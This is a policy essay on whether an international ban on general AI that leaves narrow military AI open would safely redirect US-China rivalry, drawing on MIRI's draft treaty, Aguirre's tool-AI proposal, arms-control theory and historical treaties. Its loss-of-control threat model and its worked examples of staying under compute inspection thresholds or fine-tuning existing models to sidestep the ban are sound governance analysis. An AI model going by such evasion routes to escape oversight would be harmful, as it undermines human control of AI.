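# Channeling AI rivalry into narrow military systems: a lesser risk or a new danger

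## The proposal to ban general AI and leave narrow military AI open

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both want it for their armed forces. Researchers who fear where that rivalry could end have proposed international limits on AI. The best-developed proposals would ban states and companies from building AI that can match or outdo people across most intellectual work, but would let everyone keep building AI for particular tasks. A government that signed would give up its largest AI training projects, provided its rivals gave up theirs, and would keep its programs for drones, hacking and intelligence analysis. If it refused, it and its rivals would keep all their projects, and whatever risk there is that someone builds a system nobody can control would remain. It could also hold out for a wider ban that covers AI for drones and hacking, but its rivals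 would then have to agree to give up more.

A narrow system is AI built for one task or a few related tasks, such as picking out tanks in a drone's camera feed. A general agent can plan and act over long periods across most kinds of intellectual work. If told to disable an enemy's air defenses, it might study the equipment, write the software, rent the servers and change its plan when something failed. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Such a system might outperform every weapons laboratory, general staff and spy agency at once. The proposals stem from fear of loss of control, a state in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them.

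Channeling means closing one area of an arms competition in the expectation that rivals will compete in areas left open. If Washington and Beijing stopped training larger general models and moved the money and engineers into drone swarms, that would be channeling. An area of military or intelligence competition that an agreement leaves open is a permitted domain. Three stand out:

- autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action;
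- cyber offense, meaning intrusion into an opponent's computers to steal, disable or destroy;
- surveillance, the collection and sorting of information about an opponent's forces or about a whole population.

The proposals are meant to prevent superintelligence, not to channel military rivalry into narrow AI. The idea that rivalry would move there is an inference from what the proposals leave out of the ban.

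### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues on its technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. No such agreement is in force as of October 2026. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for one does not exist, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, has to assume the signatories (the NATO states and China) to ask how such a limit might end.

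The draft draws its line mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they settle for a quantity that inspectors can count. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system through a technical body, under these rules:

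| Training compute | What a party may do |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Train without report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Train after reporting the code, the data and a compute estimate, with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing, unless the technical body grants a carve-out |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | The same reporting rules, but the ban begins at 10^23 FLOP |

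The proposed compute limit is low by industry standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about thirty. The leading companies had therefore already exceeded the limit at least tenfold.

Inspectors would also monitor the chips themselves. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, would have to sit in a declared facility open to monitoring, and parties would have 120 days to move their clusters there. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so nearly all private owners would be exempt. The threshold also fits the compute limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years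 to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP.

Better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year, so AI capabilities would keep rising under a fixed compute limit. Article VIII therefore restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose systems and into more efficient AI chips. It exempts work on specific applications that does not advance general cognitive abilities, and its examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, climate modeling and robotics for specific tasks. Article IV adds exceptions to the compute limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else the technical body's director-general deems safe. An exception can go above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China can veto it.

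### Military uses in the draft

None of the fifteen articles permits or forbids military AI as such. Scher and colleagues list mass surveillance, cyberattacks and incentives to strike first among the dangers of AI, but they think humanity could probably survive these. They wrote the articles to address the danger they think humanity could not. A defense ministry would have to work out its position from clauses written for other purposes.

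Those clauses do not all treat narrow military AI the same way. The exemption for research depends on how general a system is, so a guidance system for drones easily qualifies as robotics for a specific task. The carve-out for large training runs depends on safety, and it is unclear what a director-general would mean by deeming a weapon safe. In their notes on definitions, Scher and colleagues also suggest that the term "AI" should not cover obviously safe programs such as spellcheck or image recognition. They were presumably thinking of photo software, but image recognition also includes programs that find tanks in a video feed.

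Article VII covers military computers but allows sensitive sites more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreign inspectors. According to the notes, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but somebody must still check that their data centers are not doing dangerous AI work. In the middle band of the table, both American and Chinese inspectors must approve every run, and they may look at the code and the data first. Scher and colleagues do not spell out that the Pentagon would therefore have to show a Chinese official how it trains a weapon. Armies would probably respond by keeping their military models below 10^22 FLOP wherever they could, which would avoid inspection without breaking the rules.

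The draft also depends on two of the three permitted domains, spying and hacking, for its enforcement, so governments will not readily give up either. Parties are to check on one another with satellites, intercepted signals and cyber means. Article XII authorizes them, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is building superintelligence.

Restraint on military use appears only in an appendix, as part of a path toward the agreement. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and do not recommend it as such. In its first stage, the American and Chinese leaders pledge to avoid certain uses of AI, which the appendix does not list, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or election systems. The pledge leaves room for retaliation and does not cover espionage or attacks on military networks. The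 short version on MIRI's website drops the words "first use" and describes a broader commitment not to attack critical infrastructure with AI at all. In a later stage, the two governments would also develop voluntary limits on escalatory uses.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, is still available on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same main compute and chip limits as the November text but differs in much of what would matter to an army. A new international agency reviews training runs in the middle band, and a run counts as approved if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within thirty days. The agency keeps what it learns about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, whereas the technical body in the November text passes that information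 to Washington and Beijing. Carve-outs need two-thirds of a fifteen-member council, so no single rival could block one. The restrictions on research have no exemption for specific applications, and they cover every approach to AI outside machine learning. The website version therefore gives military training runs more confidentiality but restricts narrow research more tightly, so references to "the MIRI treaty" are ambiguous on both points unless they specify the version.

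Negotiators might address military AI anyway. Finke lists military AI and the failure of mutual deterrence, along with human extinction and unemployment, among the risks that signatories may want an agreement to reduce.

### Aguirre's tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025), a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would ban systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, and regulation that tightens with risk.

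Aguirre uses "tool AI" for any system that doesn't combine autonomy, generality and high capability. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, his least worrying examples have only one of these properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he expects that managing them will take major effort. Tool AI can still hurt people, as a chainsaw can. For systems that act on their own, Aguirre wants guaranteed limits on what they can do. By a guarantee he means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. He looks to formal verification to provide the reason, by proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as that a person can always switch it off. Engineers can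 do this today for short programs and simple properties, but doing it for AI systems is still a goal.

Aguirre argues that turning away from general AI need not weaken national security. He expects such systems to absorb power rather than give it to the countries that build them, so winning the race would only decide which country superintelligence takes over first. He also argues that society is vulnerable to attack in many places, and that public money spent on fixing these vulnerabilities would improve safety more than a race would. He proposes replacing a Manhattan Project for general AI with an "Apollo project" that has four parts, none of them a weapon: security mechanisms built into AI chips, formal verification, rewriting existing software to be provably secure, and AI for science. On military AI, he says only that if states are going to put AI into weapons and command systems, it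 must be trustworthy and secure, and that current AI is neither. He is recommending secure tools, so citing him in favor of an arms race in narrow systems would misrepresent him.

Aguirre's security argument depends heavily on its first step, because a government that believed it could keep a general agent obedient would see real military value in having one. He does not compare an army equipped with general agents to one equipped with tools. Scher and colleagues, who want much the same ban, count the loss of the American lead in AI among the ban's disadvantages.

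### A drone and a cyber agent under both proposals

Suppose an army wants a model that lets a drone follow and hit a vehicle after jamming has cut its radio link. Scher and colleagues give no compute figures for weapons, so the sizes here are assumptions: 100 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 100 billion small pieces of video to learn from. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each piece of data:

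6 × 10^8 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is less than one percent of 10^22. Sixteen H100s would finish the training in about an hour, and the army would not have to report it. It could train a model with more than 160 times as much compute before inspectors had any say. The rules for hardware are less clear. Article VI has inspectors track newly made AI chips until they reach a declared facility, which is an odd rule for a processor built into a drone, and Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an unwritten annex. If such processors count, the ban on designing more efficient AI chips applies to them as well, and the army could improve its guidance model every month but could not design more efficient chips to run it.

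Aguirre's test leads to the same answer but adds conditions. With its link cut, the drone is autonomous, and it may be extremely good at its task (he counts drone racing among the contests where AI already beats people), but it can do nothing else. Because it has only two of the three properties, he would allow it but ask for an estimate of how likely it is to hit the wrong vehicle, and for reasons to believe that estimate. The Keep The Future Human chapter also identifies life-and-death decisions as an area where automation is likely to break moral or legal rules, and Aguirre would extend existing law to cover these decisions.

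Suppose an intelligence service wants a general agent that can spend weeks breaking into unfamiliar networks, write its own tools, and do other work just as well. Training it from scratch with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about the scale of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, would use five times the compute the ceiling allows. A carve-out would require a director-general to declare the agent safe and a rival not to veto it. Aguirre would also ban the agent once it matched the best human operators, because it would then have all three properties.

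The proposals would treat the agent differently if the service built it by downloading an existing general model and training it further on intrusion. If this took 5 × 10^21 FLOP, it would use a twentieth of the limit for older models and half of what would trigger a report. The draft lets existing models go on running, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The draft would therefore allow the agent unless the other parties could show that the project materially advanced toward superintelligence, which Article I forbids. Aguirre's definition would forbid the same agent if it had all three properties at top human level, however little compute the further training used. How much the service would gain from this approach depends on how capable existing models are when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues set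 their limits with the models of mid-2025 in mind, and they warn that the longer capabilities advance before an agreement, the harder it becomes to police what people do with the models they already have.

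## When moving an arms competition counts as success

An agreement that stopped the largest AI projects but left armies free to compete over drones and hacking would not end the rivalry between the United States and China. How much that counts against the agreement depends on what arms control is supposed to achieve.

### The aims of arms control

The standard answer dates from 1961, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. They counted any military cooperation between potential enemies as arms control if it aimed to make war less likely, less destructive, or cheaper to prepare for. Egel and Vaynman complain in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (2021) that analysts like to quote this definition but then fail to apply it. None of these aims requires the two sides to stop competing. It is not even clear that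 the level of armament has to fall, according to the abstract of *The Future of Arms Control* (2021).

Two hostile states can both lose a war, so they nearly always have some military interests in common. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1991), in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, calls this the fundamental postulate of arms control. Suppose two countries keep their bombers in the open on a few airfields. Neither wants a war, but whichever attacks first would destroy most of the other's bombers, so in a crisis each might attack for fear that the other was about to. If both put their weapons on submarines that nobody can find, that fear gives them much less reason to attack. Strategists call this crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. The two countries are still enemies, and the submarines may have cost more than the bombers, but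 a war between them is less likely.

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, hoped that the armed forces themselves would eventually support such ideas. An army might likewise accept channeling because it would keep its drones.

Cheaper preparation for war has been the least successful of the three aims. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, argues in *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018) that nuclear treaties usually set off spending sprees, as governments tried to win over the Senate and to exploit or counter loopholes. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless competed for decades without going to war. Krepon credits both nuclear deterrence and the treaties, but there is no way to test which mattered more.

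Schelling and Halperin's aims concern war, but people could lose control of an AI system without a war. Applying the aims to AI is therefore an inference, though a small one, because both governments want to avoid systems they cannot correct or stop, even if they agree on nothing else.

### Huntington's two kinds of arms race

The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) argued in *Arms Races* that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anybody. They exclude certain areas from the competition and "thereby direct that competition into other channels". He believed that some arms races are more likely than others to end in war, so to him the choice of channel mattered.

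States in a quantitative race build more of the weapons they already have, while states in a qualitative race replace them with better ones. France and Germany raced mainly in quantity between 1871 and 1914, each adding soldiers when the other did. France and Britain raced in quality in the 1850s and 1860s, when first steam and then iron armor made existing warships obsolete. Huntington thought qualitative races were safer, partly because they keep rivals roughly equal and place less of a burden on the public.

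In a quantitative race, the richer or more determined state takes a lasting lead, and the state about to lose may prefer to fight while it still can. A new type of weapon removes much of the leader's advantage, because every state has to start building it from scratch. Huntington compared the result to a series of hundred-yard dashes, each from a fresh starting line. He also argued that separate laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. Even when they don't, a new weapon takes years to produce in large numbers, and by then the rival has found out and begun its own program. The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States.

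Quantitative races also take more and more money and men from civilian life. Governments have to stir up hostility toward the enemy to keep the public willing to support the race, and eventually people may prefer war to paying for it. A qualitative race mostly replaces old weapons with new ones. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. It fell again, from £35.5 million to £32.2 million, between 1903–04 and 1908–09, when the navy brought in the Dreadnought battleship.

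Huntington concluded that, until world politics changed fundamentally, a qualitative race "may well be a most desirable form of competition" between the superpowers. He was comparing it with limited war and with the total wars of the previous half century, and did not claim it was better than a settled peace.

Huntington's historical evidence is thin. He listed thirteen arms races, and when the Federation of American Scientists reprinted his essay in 1987, its editors added a classification. Five had ended in war, and the editors labeled four of those quantitative and one mixed. But four of the five ended in the Second World War and the other in the First, so they are closer to two cases than to five. Two other quantitative races petered out.

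Huntington also held that war is most likely early in an arms race, before each side has got used to the other's increases. If every new weapon starts a new race, then a fast qualitative race would always be in its early stages. He could reply that the dangerous moment comes when one state sets out to change the balance of power, and that later weapons do not repeat that moment. He does date the start of a race that way, but he never addresses the difficulty directly.

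Huntington thought that limits on the number of weapons push states to innovate and make war less likely, while limits on innovation push them to build more weapons and make war more likely. He warned that a ban on building and testing intercontinental missiles might be disastrous if it set off a race in aircraft and bases. A ban on general AI would also limit innovation, and states might respond by building enormous numbers of drones. The MIRI draft would soften this effect by letting armies keep improving narrow systems, so they would not have to compete on numbers alone. Still, Huntington's argument better supports the claim that agreements redirect competition than the claim that this one would redirect it somewhere safe.

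### The character of weapons

By the mid-1980s, the superpowers had spent more than a decade negotiating over how many missiles each could have, and Schelling thought the talks had gone wrong. In a *Foreign Affairs* article that Krepon quotes in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), Schelling blamed "the shift of interest from the character of weapons to their numbers". He saw no convincing reason to prefer smaller numbers, apart from saving money. He wanted each side to have cheap, reliable retaliatory weapons that could survive an attack but could not destroy the other side's weapons.

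In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) writes that Schelling thought the negotiators had neglected how many warheads each side had per target, how ready, fast and accurate its weapons were, and whether it could recall them after launch. Changes in these factors could make a disarming first strike more feasible even if the number of missiles stayed the same.

Accuracy and speed are improvements in quality, so Schelling worried about the kind of race that Huntington preferred. A qualitative race that produces better hiding places for missiles is safer than one that produces better ways to find them. The same goes for narrow AI. One program might track an enemy's missile submarines and another might warn of an incoming attack. The first threatens a second-strike force (nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate), while the second could help protect one. Both might need the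 same amount of training compute, which may be a fair proxy for a model's capability but does not measure how dangerous a weapon is. In that case, a compute limit could not restrict the first program without also restricting the second.

Scholars disagree about whether anyone can reliably sort weapons into stabilizing and destabilizing ones, a dispute the historian John Maurer surveys in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. Some critics argue that states cannot tell which kind a rival is deploying. Others argue that states pay little attention to the distinction when making foreign policy.

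Cameron thinks Schelling's standard leaves out much of what the treaties were for. American and Soviet leaders also used them to contain the dispute over Germany, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and manage discontent at home and among their allies. The United States kept improving its arsenal partly to reassure those allies. If Cameron is right, the continuing technology race helped make the political settlement possible, and a government might likewise sign an AI agreement only if it could keep improving its narrow weapons.

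### Four conditions for successful channeling

None of these writers offers a test for channeling, but their arguments supply the parts of one. Closing one area of a competition makes the world safer if:

1. the closed area is more dangerous than the area left open;
2. the ban adds less danger in the open area than it removes from the closed one;
3. the ban holds;
4. competition in the open area does not undermine the ban.

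Even if general agents are more dangerous than drones, banning them could increase the total danger, because the ban might move so much money and talent into drones or make governments so much bolder in using them. Schelling and Halperin saw the same problem with nuclear weapons. If states avoid local wars for fear of escalation to total war, an agreement that makes escalation less likely could lead to more local wars. In a passage that Jervis quotes, they suggested that this could be "a reasonable price" for greater assurance that a local war would stay local. By the same reasoning, more drone clashes and more hacking could be acceptable in exchange for a lower chance of losing control of AI, provided that the clashes do not grow into something comparably bad.

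Huntington's views on which agreements succeed suggest mixed prospects for a ban on general AI. He thought narrow agreements did better than broad ones, and this ban would leave most weapons unrestricted. But he also thought agreements were easier to reach in areas that mattered less to the balance of power, and governments may expect general AI to matter more than anything else. He called an agreement successful if it lasted five years or more, but a ban on superintelligence would have to last until someone learned to build it safely.

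Egel and Vaynman are more optimistic about cheating. They point out that the Soviet Union violated its 1972 treaty on missile defense and a later agreement on offensive weapons, and that neither collapsed as a result. However, a missile treaty can survive a few illegal missiles, while a single illegal superintelligence might cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. Egel and Vaynman also describe a tradeoff between transparency and secrecy, because inspectors who visit a base to look for banned weapons learn about the permitted ones too. The MIRI draft's inspections of military training runs would raise the same problem.

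Competition in a permitted domain could revive the activity the agreement banned, even if nobody cheated. This is called leakage. An army that keeps adding tasks to its drone software, for example, may end up closer to a general agent, whereas building a better submarine brings no one closer to a missile defense.

### Comparing a ban with no ban

The test compares a world with a ban to a world without one. In the world without one, states may race toward general agents while also racing in drones, hacking and surveillance. The choice is therefore between narrow competition alone and both competitions together. Let N be the danger from the narrow race without a ban and G the danger from the race toward general agents. Let N\* be the danger from the narrow race under a ban, and G\* whatever danger from general AI remains because of cheating and leakage. Channeling reduces the total danger if:

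N\* + G\* < N + G

Rearranged, this becomes:

N\* − N < G − G\*

The left side is the increase in danger from narrow AI, and only this increase counts against the ban. As an invented example, suppose a government spends $30 billion a year on general AI and $10 billion on narrow military AI, and a ban moves $5 billion from the first to the second. Critics could then point to a $15 billion program for autonomous weapons and hacking, but the ban would have added only a third of that spending.

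N\* could even be smaller than N. A state with general agents would presumably use them to design drones, find software flaws and sort intercepted messages, so all three permitted domains might be more dangerous without a ban than with one. Adding the dangers together is also a simplification, since people might recover from a war but not from a loss of control.

The comparison changes if a wider agreement is within reach. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, raised this objection in his 1987 commentary on Huntington. He pointed out that a quarter of the twelve earlier races had ended in arms control, so the superpowers could aim for an agreement to halt their own. Similarly, governments should not settle for a ban on general AI alone if they would also agree to limit autonomous weapons and cyberattacks. Huntington's preference for narrow agreements is a reason to doubt that they would,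 but they could find out by negotiating. The two approaches may also be compatible. Maurer notes that people who want disarmament often support limited treaties as first steps.

### Political conflict as the cause of war

Jervis argues that if arms control is mainly meant to prevent war, a theory of it must rest on a theory of what causes war. He thinks wars come mostly from conflicts of political interest, including disputes over territory, dominance and ideology. He finds it hard to name even one war that both sides wanted to undo immediately after it began. Two states with bad enough relations can go to war even if neither gains by striking first, while vulnerable weapons stop being a major danger if relations improve greatly.

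He also criticizes the usual analysis of crisis stability for comparing only the payoffs from striking first and being struck, which leaves out what a state expects if peace continues. If a government values peace at 0, striking first at −80 and being struck at −100, it does better to attack only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 80 percent. If it expects peace to go badly and values it at −60, the threshold drops to 50 percent, even with the same weapons. A government that expected its rival to reach superintelligence first might see peace this way, so a ban that both sides trusted could remove a reason for preventive war. But falling far behind in a permitted domain could also lower the value of peace.

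Jervis's objection applies more to the narrow race than to the ban. A company could lose control of a general agent even in a country with no enemies, so banning such agents would reduce that danger whatever causes wars. The danger of the narrow race depends much more on the political quarrel behind it. Huntington partly agreed with Jervis, observing that the most successful arms agreements came with settlements of other disputes. Argentina and Chile, for example, limited their navies in 1902 as part of a deal that also provided for arbitration of their border. If a ban on general AI left the quarrels between Washington and Beijing unresolved, it could still prevent a loss of control, but it would protect much less against a war fought with narrow systems.

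### Treaties as a way to win

Governments may leave an area open to competition because they expect to win there, however dangerous it is. Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that American officials used treaties to limit the Soviet Union where it was strong while racing ahead where the United States was strong. For instance, a 1987 treaty banned land-based intermediate-range missiles but not those on ships and aircraft, where the United States had the advantage. Maurer advises Washington to tailor limits on AI in the same way. A government that took this advice might leave the most dangerous area open if its programs were furthest ahead there.

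*The Purposes of Arms Control* gives several reasons why rivals sign such agreements: one side may have tricked the other, a weak leader may need a success at home, each side may gain a different advantage, or the two may disagree about who will benefit in the long run. An AI agreement could rest on that last disagreement, with one government betting on its drones and the other on its hackers.

A treaty signed for advantage can still make the world safer. Some American officials supported the 1972 limits on missile defense because they thought such defenses would upset the nuclear balance. Others wanted to hold the Soviet Union back until American technology was ready. The treaty limited both countries anyway. Duration is a more serious problem than motive, because officials who want an advantage tend to treat such treaties as temporary. The United States left the missile-defense treaty in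 2002, though the thirty years of restraint still had some value. A thirty-year ban on superintelligence would also have value, but if nobody used the time to learn how to control it, the original danger would return when the ban ended.

### Races in speed and software

Huntington wrote about ships, bombers and missiles, so we can only infer how far his argument applies to AI. Much of his case for parity depends on slow production. But an army could send improved guidance software to 10,000 drones overnight, and its rival might learn of the improvement only in battle. Still, the drones have to be built in factories, and a rival that steals the software or works out the same idea can copy the improvement just as fast. His point that separate laboratories reach the same answer at about the same time may hold for AI as well as it did for hydrogen bombs.

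Narrow models can also be cheap enough to meet his condition about the burden on the public. The drone-guidance model in the earlier example took about an hour to train on sixteen chips. But cheap software makes buying huge numbers of drones more worthwhile, so a race that began with better software could become a quantitative one.

Equality between rivals does little to prevent accidents when events move fast. In a note added to the 1987 reprint of Huntington, the editors wrote that very short warning times and command-and-control problems could lead to a nuclear war nobody wanted. An unwanted war could start the same way between two armies with equally good automated weapons.

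Parity can reassure governments only if they can see it, and even large armies have been hard to measure. In 1914, the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more. Intelligence services would probably find it even harder to judge the quality of a rival's military software, since an army can improve it without moving troops or building anything a satellite could photograph.

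## Three earlier agreements that left a competition open elsewhere

In July 1969, American officials met to prepare for nuclear arms talks with the Soviet Union. Gerard Smith, who headed the government's arms control agency, wanted to limit as many kinds of weapons as the two sides could check. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, he warned that leaving weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and that the government might fool itself into thinking it had accomplished something.

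Three earlier arms agreements restricted one part of a competition and left another open. In 1922, governments limited battleships but not the number of cruisers. In 1963, they banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Each case can be used to test the four conditions for successful channeling, although applying the results to AI is an inference.

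### Battleships and cruisers, 1922 to 1936

The United States called a naval conference in Washington in 1921 amid tension over China, Japan's growing strength in the Pacific and fear of an arms race at sea, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Five powers agreed to abandon their battleship programs and accept fixed totals. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) contains these limits, in tons:

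| Type of ship | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers and smaller warships | No total | No total | No total | No total | No total |

A navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, as long as none exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. The Americans had tried and failed to extend the battleship ratios to other ships. Their failure suited Britain, which thought it needed seventy cruisers to police its empire.

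Most cruisers of the time were much smaller than 10,000 tons, and navies began treating the maximum as the standard size. By 1930 Britain and its dominions had built or started fifteen of the new heavy cruisers, and Japan twelve. The United States began later, but in 1929 Congress authorized fifteen more. The treaty stopped new battleships for about a decade but "threw greater emphasis on large cruisers", according to the publisher's description of *Warships After Washington* (Pen & Sword Books). Britain came to regret the high limit because it could not afford seventy ships of that size. It tried to get the limit lowered at Geneva in 1927 and again at London in 1930, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog.

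At the London conference, the United States, Britain and Japan finally agreed to cap cruisers. The Americans could have eighteen heavy cruisers, the British fifteen and the Japanese twelve, which for Britain and Japan was roughly what they had already built. The three also capped the total tonnage of cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less. The text of the agreement, NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also includes rules for aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the Washington totals had not covered.

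Designers again worked around the limits. Japan built four large cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each, which counted as light cruisers and so complied with the rules. It planned them so that it could later swap in 8-inch guns, which would have broken the rules, and it made the swap once the treaties had lapsed.

The system collapsed in the mid-1930s. Many Japanese naval officers thought the London cruiser ratio left their fleet too weak, and the hardliners among them gained control of naval policy. Japan demanded equality, and when the others refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty two years later. The preamble of the next agreement, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), lists the United States, France and the British Commonwealth but neither Japan nor Italy. The treaty limited battleship guns to 14 inches, with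 an escape clause in case one of the Washington powers stayed out (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). Japan stayed out, and in 1937 it began building a battleship with 18-inch guns and nearly twice the tonnage the Washington treaty allowed.

The result was probably safer than an unrestricted battleship race. Cruisers could raid trade and scout, but they could not beat a battle fleet, so no government had to fear that a few more foreign cruisers would decide a war. The three main naval powers avoided a battleship race for about fourteen years. The quarrel over cruisers fed Japanese anger at the whole treaty system, which is a form of leakage. But Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and was rejecting far more than naval ratios, so it might well have left anyway.

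The negotiators were worse at predicting which ships would matter. They capped carriers at totals well above what any navy then had, and classed existing carriers as experimental so that navies could replace them at any age. They also let each power convert two hulls it would otherwise have scrapped. The U.S. Navy's account calls the resulting conversions of battleships and battlecruisers a perhaps unintended consequence. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, and both sailed with the force that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. Japan would surely have built carriers without the treaty, though perhaps later or smaller ones.

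### Nuclear tests, 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed underground tests as long as their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country. The three governments had discussed banning underground tests too, but could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes.

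Testing continued on a large scale. The United States had carried out about 300 tests by the end of 1962 and carried out more than 700 afterwards, the last in 1992. The Soviet Union had carried out about 220 by then and nearly 500 more before it stopped in 1990. The average American rate rose from about 17 a year to about 24. In the 1969 meeting, Smith mentioned that some observers thought the United States was testing more under the ban than before it.

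These averages make the treaty look worse than it was. Both countries had paused testing between 1958 and 1961, which lowers the earlier figure, and testing peaked in 1962, before the treaty. Nobody knows how many tests there would have been without a ban, but the totals do show that the treaty did not end testing.

Public health improved all the same. Wind and rain carry radioactive particles from an open-air explosion to people thousands of miles away, and some of the material gets into milk and bones. When the explosion is underground, the earth traps nearly all of it, apart from occasional leaks. The world's average dose from fallout peaked around 1963 and then fell steeply. The treaty does not deserve all the credit, since governments might have cut back on atmospheric tests anyway, but the earlier voluntary pause had collapsed. France and China never signed and kept testing in the open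 air, France until 1974 and China until 1980, though they held far fewer tests than the superpowers had.

The treaty did much less to slow the development of warheads, and some American officials never meant it to. Cameron recounts that Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, told the Senate it might even widen the American lead, since the United States was better at testing underground. Privately, he told the West German chancellor that both countries should keep expanding their forces. Cameron does credit the ban with making it much harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them. But India, a party to the treaty, exploded its first nuclear device underground in 1974 without violating it.

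The test ban greatly reduced the harm from testing, much of which fell on people with no part in the superpowers' rivalry, but it did little about the danger that somebody would use the weapons. By reducing fallout, it may also have weakened public pressure for a full ban, which did not open for signature until 1996.

The treaty also lasted, partly because it exempted underground tests. A laboratory that could test nearly everything it wanted under the Nevada desert had little reason to resume testing in the atmosphere. Underground tests substituted for the banned ones, and competition in them made the ban easier to keep.

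### Missile launchers and warheads, 1972

In May 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the treaty on missile defense and the Interim Agreement, which froze launchers for five years. On land, the United States could keep 1,054 launchers for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. At sea, the limits were 656 and 740, or up to 710 and 950 for a side that dismantled older launchers. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines from space, and the *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) mentions satellite imaging in this connection.

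The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) releases several warheads, each toward a different target. Washington could accept fewer launchers than Moscow mainly because the United States led in this technology, according to historians at the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

MIRVs weaken crisis stability because one missile can destroy several. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires them all destroys about 800 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has 200, so attacking makes no sense. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo using only 667 missiles. About 40 of the victim's missiles survive, with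 120 warheads, while the attacker still has 333 missiles with 999 warheads. Both sides can do this calculation, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first.

The example leaves out submarines and bombers. MIRVs never made a first strike safe, because an attacker that destroyed every silo would still face retaliation from submarines, and giving submarine missiles more warheads does not make the submarines easier to sink. But land-based missiles with many warheads were both the most tempting targets and the best weapons for hitting such targets. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* (Miller and Arbatov, 2021) describes a similar cycle in the earlier arms race, in which each superpower aimed at the other's nuclear forces, so each new weapon gave its rival another target to cover.

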